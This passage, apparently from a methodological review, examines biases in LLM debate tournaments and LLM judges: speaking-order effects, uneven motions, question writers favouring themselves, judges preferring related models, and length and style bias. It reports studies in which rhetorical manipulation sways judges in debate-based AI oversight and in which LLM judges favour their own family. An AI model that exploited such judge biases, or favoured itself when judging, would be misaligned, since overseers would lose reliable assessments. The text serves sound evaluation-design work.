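Agents with a fixed point of view might not give in so easily. Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, had a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent discuss American political questions. Each agent made an opening statement, argued for ten rounds and then summed up. The two partisans tried to win over the neutral agent, which was told to listen to both. In the standard set-up, all three ran on Llama 3.2, a small open model.

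In this experiment, another small model, Mistral 7B, read each agent's statements and rated how far the agent agreed with a position on the topic, on a scale from 1 to 7. The debates had no winner. Bandaru and colleagues tested all six possible speaking orders for the three agents. Order had a statistically significant effect on the average ratings in debates on abortion (p = 0.00017), climate change (p = 0.000035) and gun violence (p = 0.010).

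The effect appeared mainly in the opening statements and the first rounds. All three agents leaned further right when the Republican opened and further left when the Democrat did, so even the opposing partisan moved toward the first speaker. By the closing remarks, the difference had mostly disappeared. For their other experiments, Bandaru and colleagues had the neutral agent open so that neither partisan could sway the others by speaking first.

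In the voting experiment, speaking order still had a large effect after four rounds. One likely reason is that an agent without an assigned position stops arguing for an answer once it abandons it, and nothing then moves the discussion back toward that answer. A partisan keeps its persona throughout and has ten rounds to recover. The number of rounds may also matter by itself, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to separate these explanations.

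Ratings of the debaters' attitudes don't show what a judge would have decided. A judge also reads the early rounds, so an opener who draws everyone toward its position in the first few speeches may benefit even if the debaters' final attitudes are the same as they would have been anyway. Mistral 7B also rated each statement separately, so any preference it has about the order of a whole transcript couldn't affect the ratings.

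### Human judges and four detective stories

The most striking evidence that judges favor the first speaker comes from a study with human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 participants each read one LLM-written debate about a detective story. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each side gave one speech describing the case, one arguing for its accusation and one replying to the other side, and the same side always went first. The participants were then asked which side had accused the real culprit.

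They were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, a difference of 21.5 points (reported 95% confidence interval 11.6 to 31.5). Most of the debates contained rhetorical manipulations, the study's main subject. In the 72 judgments of unmanipulated debates, the gap was larger, at 75% against 32%.

But the study uses only four stories. The true side spoke first in every debate about two of them, *Our Quarterback Is Missing* and *The Diamond Necklace*, and second in every debate about the other two, *The Missing Briefcase* and *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy*. The gap between 63% and 41% could therefore appear without any effect of speaking order if the culprit is easier to identify in the first two stories.

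Liu and colleagues write that they balanced the speaking order so that they could estimate its effect without confounding. The true side speaks first in half of the stories, so the order is balanced against truth, but the same side always speaks first in a given story. Their regressions for this result have no term for the story, and adding a separate term for each one wouldn't help, because the effect of the story couldn't be separated from the effect of the order.

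The stories did differ greatly in difficulty. Among the 242 participants whose written explanations the researchers analysed, accuracy was 72% for the quarterback, 66% for the necklace, 51% for the trophy and 29% for the briefcase. The true side opened in the two stories with the highest accuracy, as we would expect if speaking first helped. But if order had no effect, two stories picked at random would still be the top two one time in six. Treating each story as a single observation gives a gap of 29 points with a 95% confidence interval from about −20 to 78, so we can't rule out that order made no difference.

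The 29% accuracy on the briefcase story is well below chance, so something drew participants toward the innocent suspect. The cause may have been the order, or it may have been the suspect, because for each story the researchers chose the innocent person whom readers of the original mystery had suspected most.

In the study's manipulated debates, participants chose the manipulated side 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. This gap may not be independent evidence that speaking first helps. Every story appears in both groups, so story difficulty is balanced, but the side that spoke first accused the same suspect in every version of a story. If those suspects happened to look guiltier on average, the same gap would appear even if speaking order had no effect.

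The study's LLM judges offer a rough check on this. Before recruiting participants, Liu and colleagues had six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, judge the same debates. In the four unmanipulated debates, people chose the first speaker 71% of the time, while the models did so in 9 of 24 verdicts. If the first speakers had plainly had the better case, the models should have favoured them too, so the difference is some evidence of an order effect in the human judges. The evidence is weak because the models may interpret the clues differently from people, and 24 verdicts on four debates are too few to show whether the models themselves favour one speaking position.

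The first speaker plausibly has an advantage in this format, because the participants never saw the original story and the opening speech was also their introduction to the case. To measure any advantage, the researchers would need to run two sets of debates on each story, one with the culprit's accuser speaking first and one with the accuser speaking second.

### Why opening helps in some formats and closing in others

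A first-speaker advantage in one experiment is compatible with a last-speaker advantage in another, because the same seat gives a debater different opportunities under different rules.

The rule about changing sides may matter most. In the voting experiment, the first speaker could win by getting the others to abandon their answers before they had argued for them. In a judged debate, B has to oppose the motion even if A's opening speech is excellent, though A can still influence which points B discusses. The 21-point effect among voting agents is therefore a poor estimate of the first speaker's advantage in a debate with assigned sides.

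The last speech is also worth more when a judge decides after the debate than when the debaters vote. The final speaker then addresses the only one whose opinion counts, and nobody can reply, whereas voting debaters have already made up their minds. This could explain part of the preference for the closing side that Liu, Liu and He found in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although those models may also have given more weight to whatever they read last.

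Two experiments with the same agents can find opposite order effects if one reorders texts and the other reorders turns. Suppose three agents write their answers independently and a fourth reads them all before deciding. If the fourth gives the most weight to what it read last, it will favour the last answer. If the agents instead speak in turn, the first one's answer shapes what the second and third say, and all three may support the first speaker's position by the time the fourth reads the discussion. The fourth would then favour that position while still giving the most weight to the last text, because the last text repeats the first. The results of Zhang and colleagues and of Xu, Hooi and Qiao fit this pattern, though they used different set-ups and neither tested it directly.

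The judge's prior knowledge could matter too. A judge who has read the detective story, or knows the arguments about cars in city centres, has less reason to adopt the opener's account of what the dispute is about. A longer debate gives the other side more time to replace that account, as the political debates suggest, but when the speakers alternate, one of them still speaks last.

The seat term in the first section's equation can therefore be positive or negative, so an organiser has to estimate it for her own format and judge. Role swaps, the usual remedy, change the debaters' sides as well as their seats. To measure the effect of the seat alone, she also has to run the same motion with the speaking order reversed and each debater keeping its side.

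## Uneven motions and the influence of whoever writes the question

Even if two debaters speak simultaneously and the judge has no slot preference, one may have the easier side. This motion imbalance comes from the choice and wording of the question. If one debater wrote the question, the question may also favor that debater on either side.

### What favours a side before anyone speaks

The motion in the invented debate is "Cities should ban private cars from their centres", and its wording sets how much PRO has to prove. If "ban" were replaced with "restrict", PRO could defend a modest congestion charge. If "cities" were replaced with "all cities", CON would only need to find one city where a ban makes no sense.

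The burden of proof matters when the judge can't decide. A judge who expects whoever proposes a change to justify it will give an undecided debate to CON.

One side may also have more evidence to draw on, which for a language model mostly means evidence in its training data. Finally, the judge may already have an opinion about car bans.

All four influences are part of the side term in the equation from the first section. An organiser who only wants to rank debaters doesn't need to know which influences are present if she can measure their total effect.

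### Measuring the imbalance of one motion

Let $q$ be A's advantage in quality over B, and $s$ the advantage of arguing PRO on this motion, both in log-odds. If seats and slots make no difference, A's log-odds of winning are $q + s$ as PRO and $q - s$ as CON. The average of the two is $q$ and half the difference is $s$, as with a slot swap.

Suppose A wins 80% of its debates on a motion as PRO (log-odds 1.39) and 40% as CON (−0.41). The average of the two log-odds, 0.5, is A's advantage in skill, and half the difference between them, 0.9, is PRO's advantage. Between two equally good debaters, PRO would win 71% of debates on this motion.

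A reliable estimate takes many debates. With 20 debates in each role, the 95% confidence interval for $s$ runs from about 0.2 to 1.6, so the organiser would know that PRO has an advantage but not whether it is slight or large. She would learn almost nothing about a motion from a single role swap. In a tournament, she can pool the debates from all the pairs that argued the motion and estimate a strength for each debater and an imbalance for each motion.

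If PRO also opens every debate, $s$ includes the value of opening. If opening is worth the same on every motion, differences in $s$ still show how much more one motion favours PRO than another. For example, estimates of 0.9 for cars and 0.1 for school uniforms mean that the car motion favours PRO by 0.8 more than the uniform motion does. To find out whether the uniform motion is balanced, the organiser has to vary the speaking order.

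Having a model debate itself is quicker, because $q$ is then zero and the log-odds of PRO's share of wins give $s$ directly. When Moniri and colleagues had Llama-2-7b debate itself, the same side won both runs on 24 of 25 topics. If all the topics were equally lopsided, that rate of agreement would mean the favoured side wins about 98% of the time, a log-odds advantage of 3.9. The true figure may be lower, because the model may have produced nearly the same debate twice. A stronger debater might also find a good case for a side that Llama-2-7b couldn't defend.

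An imbalance of 3.9 would make a motion almost useless for ranking, even with role swaps. If A is better than B by half a unit and they debate a balanced motion twice, swapping roles, A wins both debates 39% of the time and B wins both 14% of the time. On the lopsided motion, they split the two debates 96% of the time, so the comparison is fair but almost never shows who is better.

Totals across motions can hide imbalances in individual motions. Even an equal split between PRO and CON would not show that any single motion was balanced, since half the motions could strongly favour PRO and the other half CON. In the human debates from debate.org, CON led by 0.2 to 0.5 units, and part of that lead may come from CON speaking last in most of them.

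The organiser can separate the effect of the wording from that of the subject by also running the opposite motion, "Cities should allow private cars in their centres". The critics of cars are now CON, so their opponents have the burden of proof, but the evidence and the judge's opinion about cars are the same. Suppose that, between equally good debaters, the critics win 60% of the time as PRO on the original motion and 70% as CON on the opposite one. The average of the two log-odds, 0.6, is the critics' advantage from the subject, and half the difference between them, 0.2, is the advantage of arguing CON.

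### Judges' opinions on questions that divide people

If the judge has an opinion on the motion, one side has to overcome it. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel et al., 2025) tested whether LLMs stay neutral on questions that divide people. Its No-Consensus Benchmark draws on ten datasets on subjects such as moral dilemmas, political controversies, matters of taste and unsolved scientific problems. Every question has two defensible answers. Where a dataset recorded how people answered, the benchmark generally includes only questions on which at most 70% chose the same answer.

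Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, answered these questions directly, with "debatable" or a similar reply as an option. They also judged short texts for the two answers, as a pair and one at a time. Finally, each model judged three-round debates between two copies of itself, reading each debate in both orders. The measure of neutrality was the share of "debatable" answers or ties.

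The models were generally most neutral when they answered directly. Comparing a pair of texts lowered neutrality for every model and dataset. Judging a debate also lowered it in almost every case on controversial, subjective, moral, causal and unsolved questions. The exceptions were Llama models, which became more neutral after debates about social norms or ambiguous inferences.

Radharapu and colleagues also had each model judge debates between other models. The share of ties depended mainly on which model judged and hardly on which models debated. They conclude that judges keep their initial stance however persuasive the debate is.

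The share of ties is weak evidence for that conclusion. A judge with no opinion would also name a winner if one side argued better, and two judges with opposite opinions could call the same number of ties. The stable rates may only show how readily each model calls a tie. This seems to depend on the prompt, because GPT-4o often picked one of the two answers when the instructions didn't offer a neutral one.

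The judges' explanations are better evidence of their opinions. In moral dilemmas, the judges often favoured saving more lives. On political questions such as removing "In God We Trust" from US currency, they relied on constitutional precedent. They tended to answer "no" when the scientific evidence was mixed, for instance on whether cranberry juice prevents urinary infections. This tendency works like a burden of proof on whoever makes the claim, so it would favour CON on any motion that asserts an effect.

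However, when GPT-4o judged the answers "yes" and "no" without supporting text, it scored both very low and showed almost no preference between them. Its opinions may therefore affect the verdict mainly by influencing which arguments it finds convincing.

An organiser can look for differences in opinion between judges by giving them the same transcripts and comparing PRO's share of wins on each motion. If one judge gives PRO 65% of the debates about cars and another gives it 45%, the debaters and their evidence can't explain the difference. But this comparison doesn't reveal an opinion that all the judges share, and models trained on similar text may well agree. The models in this experiment are from 2023 and 2024, so a current judge may lean differently on the same questions.

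### Debates with one true answer

When a debate is about two answers and one of them is true, the imbalance is part of the design. The debater with the true answer usually has better evidence, and the judge may already know the answer. The size of the advantage depends on which wrong answer is chosen. If the debate is about the capital of Australia, a debater can make a case for Sydney, but not for Paris. The choice of innocent suspect may have had a similar effect in the detective stories from the previous section.

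*Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (Cao and Zhao, 2025) turns 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test that covers many subjects, into debates by removing the wrong options. The PRO debater receives the official answer and defends it. The CON debater is told that this answer is incorrect and has to propose and defend another one. The judge doesn't see which answer is official. After at least two rounds, it can name a winner or ask for another round. If there is no clear winner after five rounds, PRO wins.

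PRO therefore usually defends the correct answer and also wins undecided debates. To offset this, Cao and Zhao had every pair of the eleven models debate all 50 questions twice, switching roles the second time, for a total of 5,500 debates. Every model defended the official answer equally often, so a fixed advantage for PRO could not put one model above another.

Their results by role allow a rough estimate of this advantage. Against DeepSeek V3, the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B won 22% of its debates as PRO and 12% as CON. The formula above gives PRO an advantage of 0.36, so PRO would win 59% of debates between equal opponents. With 50 debates in each role, the 95% confidence interval for the advantage runs from about −0.2 to 0.9.

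The advantage was even smaller when Llama 3.1 8B debated a copy of itself that had been fine-tuned on the test questions. The copy won 48% of its debates as PRO and 44% as CON, so PRO won about 52% overall. We would expect the official answer to help PRO more than that. Perhaps small models argue too poorly to benefit from defending the truth, or the CON debater usually found a plausible alternative.

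Fine-tuning raised the copy's accuracy on the questions from 50% to 82%. In debates with DeepSeek V3, its win rate rose from 22% to 26% as PRO and fell from 12% to 6% as CON. Cao and Zhao take this as a sign that it had memorised the answers without understanding them better. The explanation is plausible, but as CON the copy won three of 50 debates instead of six, a difference that could easily be chance.

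Role exchange also doesn't cancel the imbalance exactly in this design, because each CON debater invents its own alternative. On the question about Australia, A might propose Sydney and B Melbourne, so the two halves of the swap would be different debates. A model therefore benefits from being good at choosing a wrong answer. An organiser who doesn't want to count this as debating skill can fix both answers in advance, as Kenton and colleagues did. Cao and Zhao dropped the original wrong options, though, to avoid forcing models to defend obviously false answers.

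They cite the consistency of their ranking as evidence that role exchange works. The results from one role alone contained a few loops, in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. When they combined the roles, only one marginal inconsistency remained among the 55 pairs of models. But combining the roles also doubles the number of debates per pair, which alone would remove some loops that were due to chance.

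In a smaller tournament among four debaters, the judge, Mistral 7B, kept returning verdicts in the wrong format, and the program counted these as wins for PRO. This is about as strong a side bias as a judge can have. The four debaters finished with 149, 150, 150 and 151 wins out of 300. Exchanging roles kept the bias from favoring any debater, but the nearly equal scores didn't show who debated better.

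### How a question writer can help a debater

Having the models swap sides doesn't remove the bias introduced by whoever writes the question. If a model writes a question about a subject it knows unusually well, it has that advantage whichever side it argues.

Three of the ways in which A could benefit involve the content of the questions. A may choose topics that it knows, phrase questions in a way that it handles well, or supply an answer key that contains its own mistakes. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, measured all three in tests of question answering. Seven models each wrote tests in mathematics and language understanding, and all seven took every test. A model's self-bias is the difference between its relative score on its own test and its relative score on a human-written one:

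$$\text{self-bias} = \frac{\text{its accuracy on its own test}}{\text{average accuracy on that test}} - \frac{\text{its accuracy on the human test}}{\text{average accuracy on that test}}$$

The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the models average 60% on a test, a self-bias of 0.103 adds about 6 percentage points to the score of the model that wrote it.

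Some models had probably seen the human-written tests in training, which raises their scores on those tests and makes their self-bias look too low. This distorts the values for individual models but not the averages, because the seven models were also the reference group. Their relative scores on the human test therefore average exactly 1, regardless of what they had seen.

Differences in difficulty are a more serious problem. A strong model that scores 90% on a test with an average of 80% has a relative score (its score divided by the average) of 1.13, but on a harder test it might score 60% against an average of 45%, which gives 1.33. An easy test raises a weak model's relative score towards 1. If strong models write hard tests and weak models write easy ones, both will appear to favour themselves even if their questions don't suit them in any other way.

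To separate the three sources, Yuan and colleagues changed one part of a test at a time. For the answer key, they used the model's own answers to human-written questions. For topics, they had OpenAI's o3-mini, standing in for people, rephrase and answer the model's questions. For phrasing, they had the model rephrase human-written questions.

| Source of the writer's advantage | Mathematics | Language understanding |
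|---|---|---|
| Errors in the answer key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of topics | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Phrasing | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The parts add up to slightly more than the total self-bias because they come from separate experiments. Errors in the answer key account for most of the bias. A debate on an open motion has no answer key, so only the two smaller parts would apply.

If a model debates answers it wrote, its errors could again affect the result. When an official answer is false, the mistaken reasoning behind it would give the model ready-made arguments for defending it, but the model might also miss the flaw when it has to attack that answer. Swapping roles might or might not balance these effects.

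Human checks can remove many errors from an answer key. For *ProMQA* (Hasegawa, Imrattanatrai and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o wrote 500 questions with answers about videos of people cooking. Two people checked each question independently, a third settled disagreements, and 401 questions remained. The checkers looked for unclear questions and wrong answers, but a clear question with a correct answer can still be on a topic that suits GPT-4o.

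The question writer can also influence the results by keeping only difficult questions. Suppose A and B each fail 300 of 1,000 questions, including 150 that both fail. If the organiser keeps only the questions that A fails, A scores zero and B scores 50%, although the two are equally good. If she keeps the 450 questions that at least one of them fails, A and B both score 33%, but a third model, C, may do better because its failures played no part in the selection. If C also fails 300 of the 1,000 questions, 225 of them in the filtered set, it scores 50%. Dropping lopsided motions after a pilot is also a filter, so the organiser should run the pilot with models that won't compete.

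### When the writer's own style helps it

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, measured the writer's advantage in translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 wrote texts in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, and all three translated every text into English. The researchers defined self-bias as a model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two models' tests. First place is rank 1, so a negative value means the model ranks higher on its own test.

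An independent program scored the translations, which isolated the effect of writing the texts. Averaged over four languages, the self-bias was −0.12 for Gemini, −0.24 for GPT-4.1 and −0.09 for Claude, so writing the texts moved GPT-4.1 up by about a quarter of a place among three. When each model also judged the translations, the self-bias grew to −0.26, −0.29 and −0.55 respectively, and each model ranked itself first on average.

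The advantage seems to come partly from repetitive writing. Many repeated phrases appeared in 22% of Gemini's texts, 6% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. A model translated its own repetitive texts better than the other models did. When Xu and colleagues compared each model's 50 most varied texts with its 50 least varied, the self-bias from writing was smaller on the varied texts for all three models.

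Asking for a model answer along with the question can also make the question easier. When the models had to write a reference translation with each text, the texts became easier to translate. For Gemini in Bemba, the error score fell from 8.5 to 2.7. A writer that has to supply an answer may avoid questions it can't answer well.

The effect of writing was much smaller in English, the language of most LLM debates. When the models wrote English texts and translated them into Aymara or Bemba, the self-bias from writing was between −0.08 and 0.05. The comparison is imperfect because translating into these languages is a different task.

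Xu and colleagues also had the models write chatbot prompts and judge the replies. They describe self-bias as near zero for English and Korean prompts. This is true of Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1's self-bias was about −0.2 in both languages, almost the same as for Bemba prompts. Because the models did both tasks, GPT-4.1's result may reflect its judging more than its writing.

### Auto-Arena, where the question writer competes

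*Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combines model-written questions with debates. One LLM writes the questions, in categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. Two models then answer, criticise each other's answers and ask each other follow-up questions, and a committee of five LLMs picks the winner. The debaters are not assigned sides, so neither can be given the harder one. But the model that writes the questions also takes part in the tournament.

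Zhao and colleagues use several safeguards against favouritism. They don't tell the question writer that it will compete, and they don't limit it to questions it is confident it can answer. The follow-up questions let both debaters influence what the debate is about. The committee excludes the debaters and other models from their families.

Keeping the writer uninformed prevents deliberate favouritism, but a model can choose familiar topics without intending to help itself. One rule in the writer's prompt may encourage this by requiring a question that "can be answered by the chatbot itself without additional inputs". The rule probably exists to exclude questions that need an attached file, but a model could interpret it as an instruction to ask only what it can answer.

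The follow-up questions should reduce the writer's influence. They also make question writing part of the contest, because each debater tries to ask a question its opponent will answer badly.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether models have an advantage in debates on questions they wrote themselves. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku each wrote 30 mathematics questions, and the two models debated both sets. GPT-4 won 80% of the debates on its own questions and 77% on Haiku's. In a related comparison, it won 76% on 30 mathematics questions written by people.

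Zhao and colleagues conclude that any bias is too small to change the ranking. This holds for these two models, but the difference of 3 points has a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the experiment can't rule out a substantial bias. GPT-4 was also so much better that a moderate bias couldn't have changed the winner. If writing the questions were worth 0.5 units of log-odds, GPT-4 would have won about 86% on its own questions and 69% on Haiku's. With the same bias, two equally good models would each win 62% on their own questions, so whichever model wrote the questions would rank higher.

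Mathematics is also a narrow test, because a model that writes motions about politics or ethics has more freedom to choose subjects and wording that suit it.

### Several writers, or one that doesn't compete

The experiment with two writers is a small version of a crossed design, in which every pair of debaters argues questions from every writer. Let $q$ be A's lead over B in quality, measured in log-odds, and let $w_A$ and $w_B$ be the advantages A and B have on their own questions. A's log-odds of beating B are $q + w_A$ on A's questions and $q - w_B$ on B's, which average to $q + (w_A - w_B)/2$. This average equals $q$ only if both writers gain equally from their own questions. If A gains 0.6 and B gains 0.2, the average overstates A's lead by 0.2.

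Adding questions from an outside writer helps to detect this problem. If those questions suit both debaters equally, the results on them give $q$ directly, and the organiser can work out $w_A$ and $w_B$ from the other two sets. But if A writes every question, no amount of data can separate its writing advantage from its quality.

| Who writes the questions | What the design removes | What can still favour a debater |
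|---|---|---|
| One of the debaters | Nothing | Its own topics, phrasing and answer key |
| All the debaters, in equal shares | Writing advantages of equal size | A larger writing advantage than the others have |
| One model that doesn't compete | Any debater's advantage from writing | Topics or phrasing that happen to suit one debater |
| Several models that don't compete | The same, and most quirks of a single writer | Preferences that the writers share |

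An organiser can use several writers without running more debates, for example by taking 20 questions from each of three writers instead of 60 from one. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, self-bias fell from 0.031 with three writers to 0.008 with seven when all writers were weighted equally. Giving less weight to writers whose tests disagreed with the combined results lowered the figure for seven writers to 0.005.

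A model that writes the questions may be biased even if it doesn't compete. Xu and colleagues also had their three models write tests for three open models and judge the results. In Bemba, Gemini and Claude gave Qwen3-32B average ranks of 2.34 and 2.29, while GPT-4.1 gave it 2.56. The organiser should at least avoid question writers from the same model family as a debater, as Auto-Arena does for its judges.

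Choosing an outside writer need not lower the quality of the questions. In a trial by Hasegawa and colleagues, a human checker approved 71% of GPT-4o's questions, 69% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's and 68% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

People can write the questions too. Hasegawa and colleagues estimated that writing 500 questions with answers would take 40 hours and cost 800 dollars, based on one person who wrote 50 in four hours. Writing by hand is expensive for a large benchmark, but at the same pace, a set of 25 motions like the one Moniri and colleagues used would take about two hours.

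## Judges that favour related models, length or style

Swapping roles between two debates can change a debater's seat, side and speaking slot, but its writing style stays the same. If the judge favours that style for reasons other than the argument, the debater benefits in both debates.

Suppose B argues better than A by 0.2 units of log-odds, but the judge's bias towards A adds 0.7 to A's log-odds of winning, and the motion adds 0.9 for whichever debater argues PRO. A's log-odds are then 1.4 as PRO and −0.4 as CON. Averaging the two removes the advantage of arguing PRO but not the judge's bias, so A averages 0.5 and looks like the better debater.

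The organiser can detect the judge's preferences by changing the judge or the text. If a second judge reads the same transcripts and its preferences add only 0.1 units to A's average, that average falls to −0.1. The drop of 0.6 is the difference between what the two judges' preferences add. It doesn't show how much either result still depends on preference, because the second judge has preferences too.

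### Judges and contestants from the same family

Hiding the debaters' names doesn't prevent self-preference, because a judge can still respond to a familiar style. Researchers test for it by having several judges score several debaters, then comparing the scores judges give to related models with other scores. The result depends on which other scores they use.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (*Who Judges Matters*, 2026) ran such a test with four families of open models from 2024. The models answered 194 chatbot prompts, and a judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders. The answers from a judge's own family came from a related model, not from the judge itself. In the table, support is the share of comparisons a family won. A pair counts as half a win if the verdict changed with the order.

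| Family | Support from its own judge | Its own judge's average support for the other families | Average support from the other judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 48.6% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 48.6% | 50.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 50.1% | 42.1% |

The Qwen judge gave Qwen 16 points more support than it gave the other families, while the Yi judge seems to have had no preference for Yi. These differences mostly reflected the quality of the answers. The other judges also favoured Qwen's answers most and Yi's least, and a judge's apparent bias towards its own family correlated at 0.95 with the strength of that family's answers.

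A better comparison has different judges assess the same answers. Each of the four model families received more support from its own judge than from the others, by 3.4 points for Llama, 7.6 for both Qwen and Yi, and 8.4 for Gemma.

Judges' true preference for related models may be larger than the average advantage of 6.7 points that Awuni and colleagues found, because 55% of the pairs changed winner with the order and so couldn't show a family preference. Among the remaining pairs, the average advantage was 21 points. However, judges whose verdicts changed less often with the order supplied more of those pairs, so 21 points isn't a corrected estimate either.

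### Bias, quality and shared standards

Even the better comparison doesn't prove that the judge is wrong. For example, a family of models may have learned that a good answer admits uncertainty, and a judge from that family may reward this more than other judges do. If that standard is sensible, the related judge may be more accurate.

Awuni and colleagues tested whether differences in quality explained the same-family effect by adding the verdicts of two human annotators to their model. The effect was almost unchanged, so differences that the annotators noticed didn't explain it. The test could miss smaller differences, since the annotators agreed on only two thirds of the items.

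Researchers can separate justified self-preference from harmful self-preference on questions with known answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used mathematics problems and other objectively checkable tasks, and found that some self-preference reflects better answers.

A judge can also seem to favour its own answers because the question is hard for it. If it got a problem wrong, it may well choose its own wrong answer over a correct one, but it might have chosen the same wrong answer from any other model. Puig-Hall and Oozeer (2026) therefore compare how often a judge wrongly picks its own answer with how often it wrongly picks another model's. They estimate that this baseline could reduce the measurement error by 89.6%. The same comparison would work in debates on questions with known answers. The organiser would have a model related to the judge and an unrelated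 model each defend the same wrong answer in separate debates, and count how often the judge accepts it from each.

Familiarity is one possible cause of self-preference. A language model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment it reads, and for the judges in *Who Judges Matters*, text from related models was about twice as predictable per fragment as text from other families. Accounting for predictability reduced the same-family effect of about 0.3 log-odds units by 61%. This doesn't show that familiarity causes the preference, because the same features could make a text both predictable and good. But the judges also tended to favour predictable text regardless of family, so an unrelated judge may still favour the debater whose writing is more predictable to it.

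The strength of self-preference varies widely between studies. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked eight answers to medical questions and put answers from their own model family an average of 1.27 places higher than other judges did. That average includes each judge's own answer, so it doesn't isolate a preference for related models. *UDA* (2025) reports self-preference ranging from −38% to +90% across judges on one set of chatbot prompts, where a negative value means a judge underrates itself. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimates a positive self-bias for GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but a negative one for Llama 3 8B.

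*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family preference in a test with three answer-writing models. It subtracted human ratings of the same answers from the judges' scores to remove differences in quality, then subtracted the average effect among unrelated judges. The remaining effect was at most 0.035 standard deviations in either direction. An organiser therefore can't assume that a related judge will help a debater, or know by how much.

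### Self-preference in debates

The clearest test of self-preference in debates uses models that are now obsolete. In *Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems* (Panickssery, Sudhir and JacksonKaunismaa, 2024), seven models debated the answers to school mathematics problems, with one side defending the correct answer and the other a wrong one. Four models judged, and each judge's verdicts produced a separate set of Elo ratings, a chess measure of strength similar to the Bradley–Terry model.

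Judges tended to give higher ratings to debaters similar to themselves. The GPT-3.5 Turbo judge sided most often with the GPT-3.5 Turbo debater, and the Llama 2 7B judge with the Llama 2 13B debater. Both GPT judges, but neither Llama judge, ranked Llama 2 7B last.

Argument quality probably doesn't explain the two judges' favourites, because the debaters included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were much stronger. The judges' own ability might explain them. A weak judge may find arguments at its own level easier to follow, and a stronger judge may be quicker to notice Llama 2 7B's mistakes. With only four judges, Panickssery and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of a judge's ability from that of its model family.

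Moniri and colleagues' ranking from the same year shows how easily other differences between judges can look like self-preference. Llama-2-13b lost to Mixtral by five topics to none with GPT-4 as judge, but Llama-2-13b won by eight to four with Llama-3-70b as judge. The winners of Llama-2-13b's matches against the other seven opponents stayed the same.

A Llama judge favouring a Llama debater could explain the reversal, but not why Llama-2-13b also did better against other Llama models with the new judge. Its deficit shrank from 7 topics to 4 against Llama-2-70b, and from 11 to 6 against Llama-3-70b. Llama-3-70b was itself the new judge, so self-preference should have increased the second deficit. It may have favoured something else about Llama-2-13b's arguments, or some of the changes may have been chance.

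A tournament organiser can measure self-preference without running new debates by giving the finished transcripts to judges from several model families and comparing their support for each debater. Awuni and colleagues did this with chatbot answers.

### Padding and substance

A longer speech may win because the judge favours length or because it contains more good arguments. To isolate the preference for length, researchers pad a text without adding substance. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) prompts a model to add relevant sentences that introduce no new information and leave the style unchanged.

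Soumik (2026), in a different paper also called *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges on padded answers and on truncated ones. Three judges preferred the padded versions, with scores of +0.24 to +0.44 on a scale where zero is neutral. GPT-4o was almost neutral at −0.04, and the Claude judge slightly preferred the shorter versions, at −0.12. But all five chose the complete answer over the truncated one at least 88% of the time. A preference for long answers in ordinary data could therefore come from a judge that favours padding or from one that favours completeness. Yang and colleagues found that stronger judges had less length bias, but still some.

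*AudioJudge* (2025) tested for length bias using pairs of spoken chatbot answers that people had rated as equally good, and found that every judge model preferred the longer answer. The bias hardly affected the ranking of the chatbots, partly because only about 20% of the pairs were ties and partly because length didn't favour particular chatbots. Length may favour particular models in a debate tournament, where one debater may use all the space it gets while another is brief.

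To test a judge for length bias, an organiser can pad A's speeches in a finished debate, even though she can't reorder them. If the added sentences make no new points, B's replies still answer everything A said. She can then have the judge read the original and padded versions several times each. If A wins more often with the padding, the judge favours longer speeches.

Correcting for length itself would go too far, because a longer speech may win by answering more objections. Suppose B raises three objections to a car ban, on deliveries, disabled residents and lost trade. A's 250-word speech that answers all three should beat a 100-word speech that answers one. But added content doesn't always improve an argument. A can list ten weak points so that B has no room to answer them all, and a judge that counts unanswered points will reward the tactic.

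Giving debaters the same word limit avoids much of the length bias, since deciding what to include becomes part of the skill. But the limit chosen can affect how well the judge decides. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, most of the small open models tested made the fewest confident mistakes when arguments had 90 to 120 words. Shorter arguments may have lacked the detail to expose a falsehood, while longer ones left more room for rhetoric. Beyond 120 words, Mistral 7B made more confident mistakes, while Phi-4 14B stayed fairly steady.

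### When style counts as quality

Style is harder to separate from argument quality. Clear wording helps listeners follow a case, so most people would count it as part of arguing well, but formal or confident wording can make a weak case sound strong. When Moniri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the main reason behind each verdict, it gave clarity and coherence most often. Those are reasonable grounds for a verdict, but they may not be what led GPT-4 to its decisions.

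Presentation can also sway human judges. In their detective-story study, Liu and colleagues found that rhetorical changes to one side's speeches moved human verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, although some of the changes also altered the content. But better presentation doesn't guarantee a win with people. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B scored higher for presentation but won only 51.2% of the debates.

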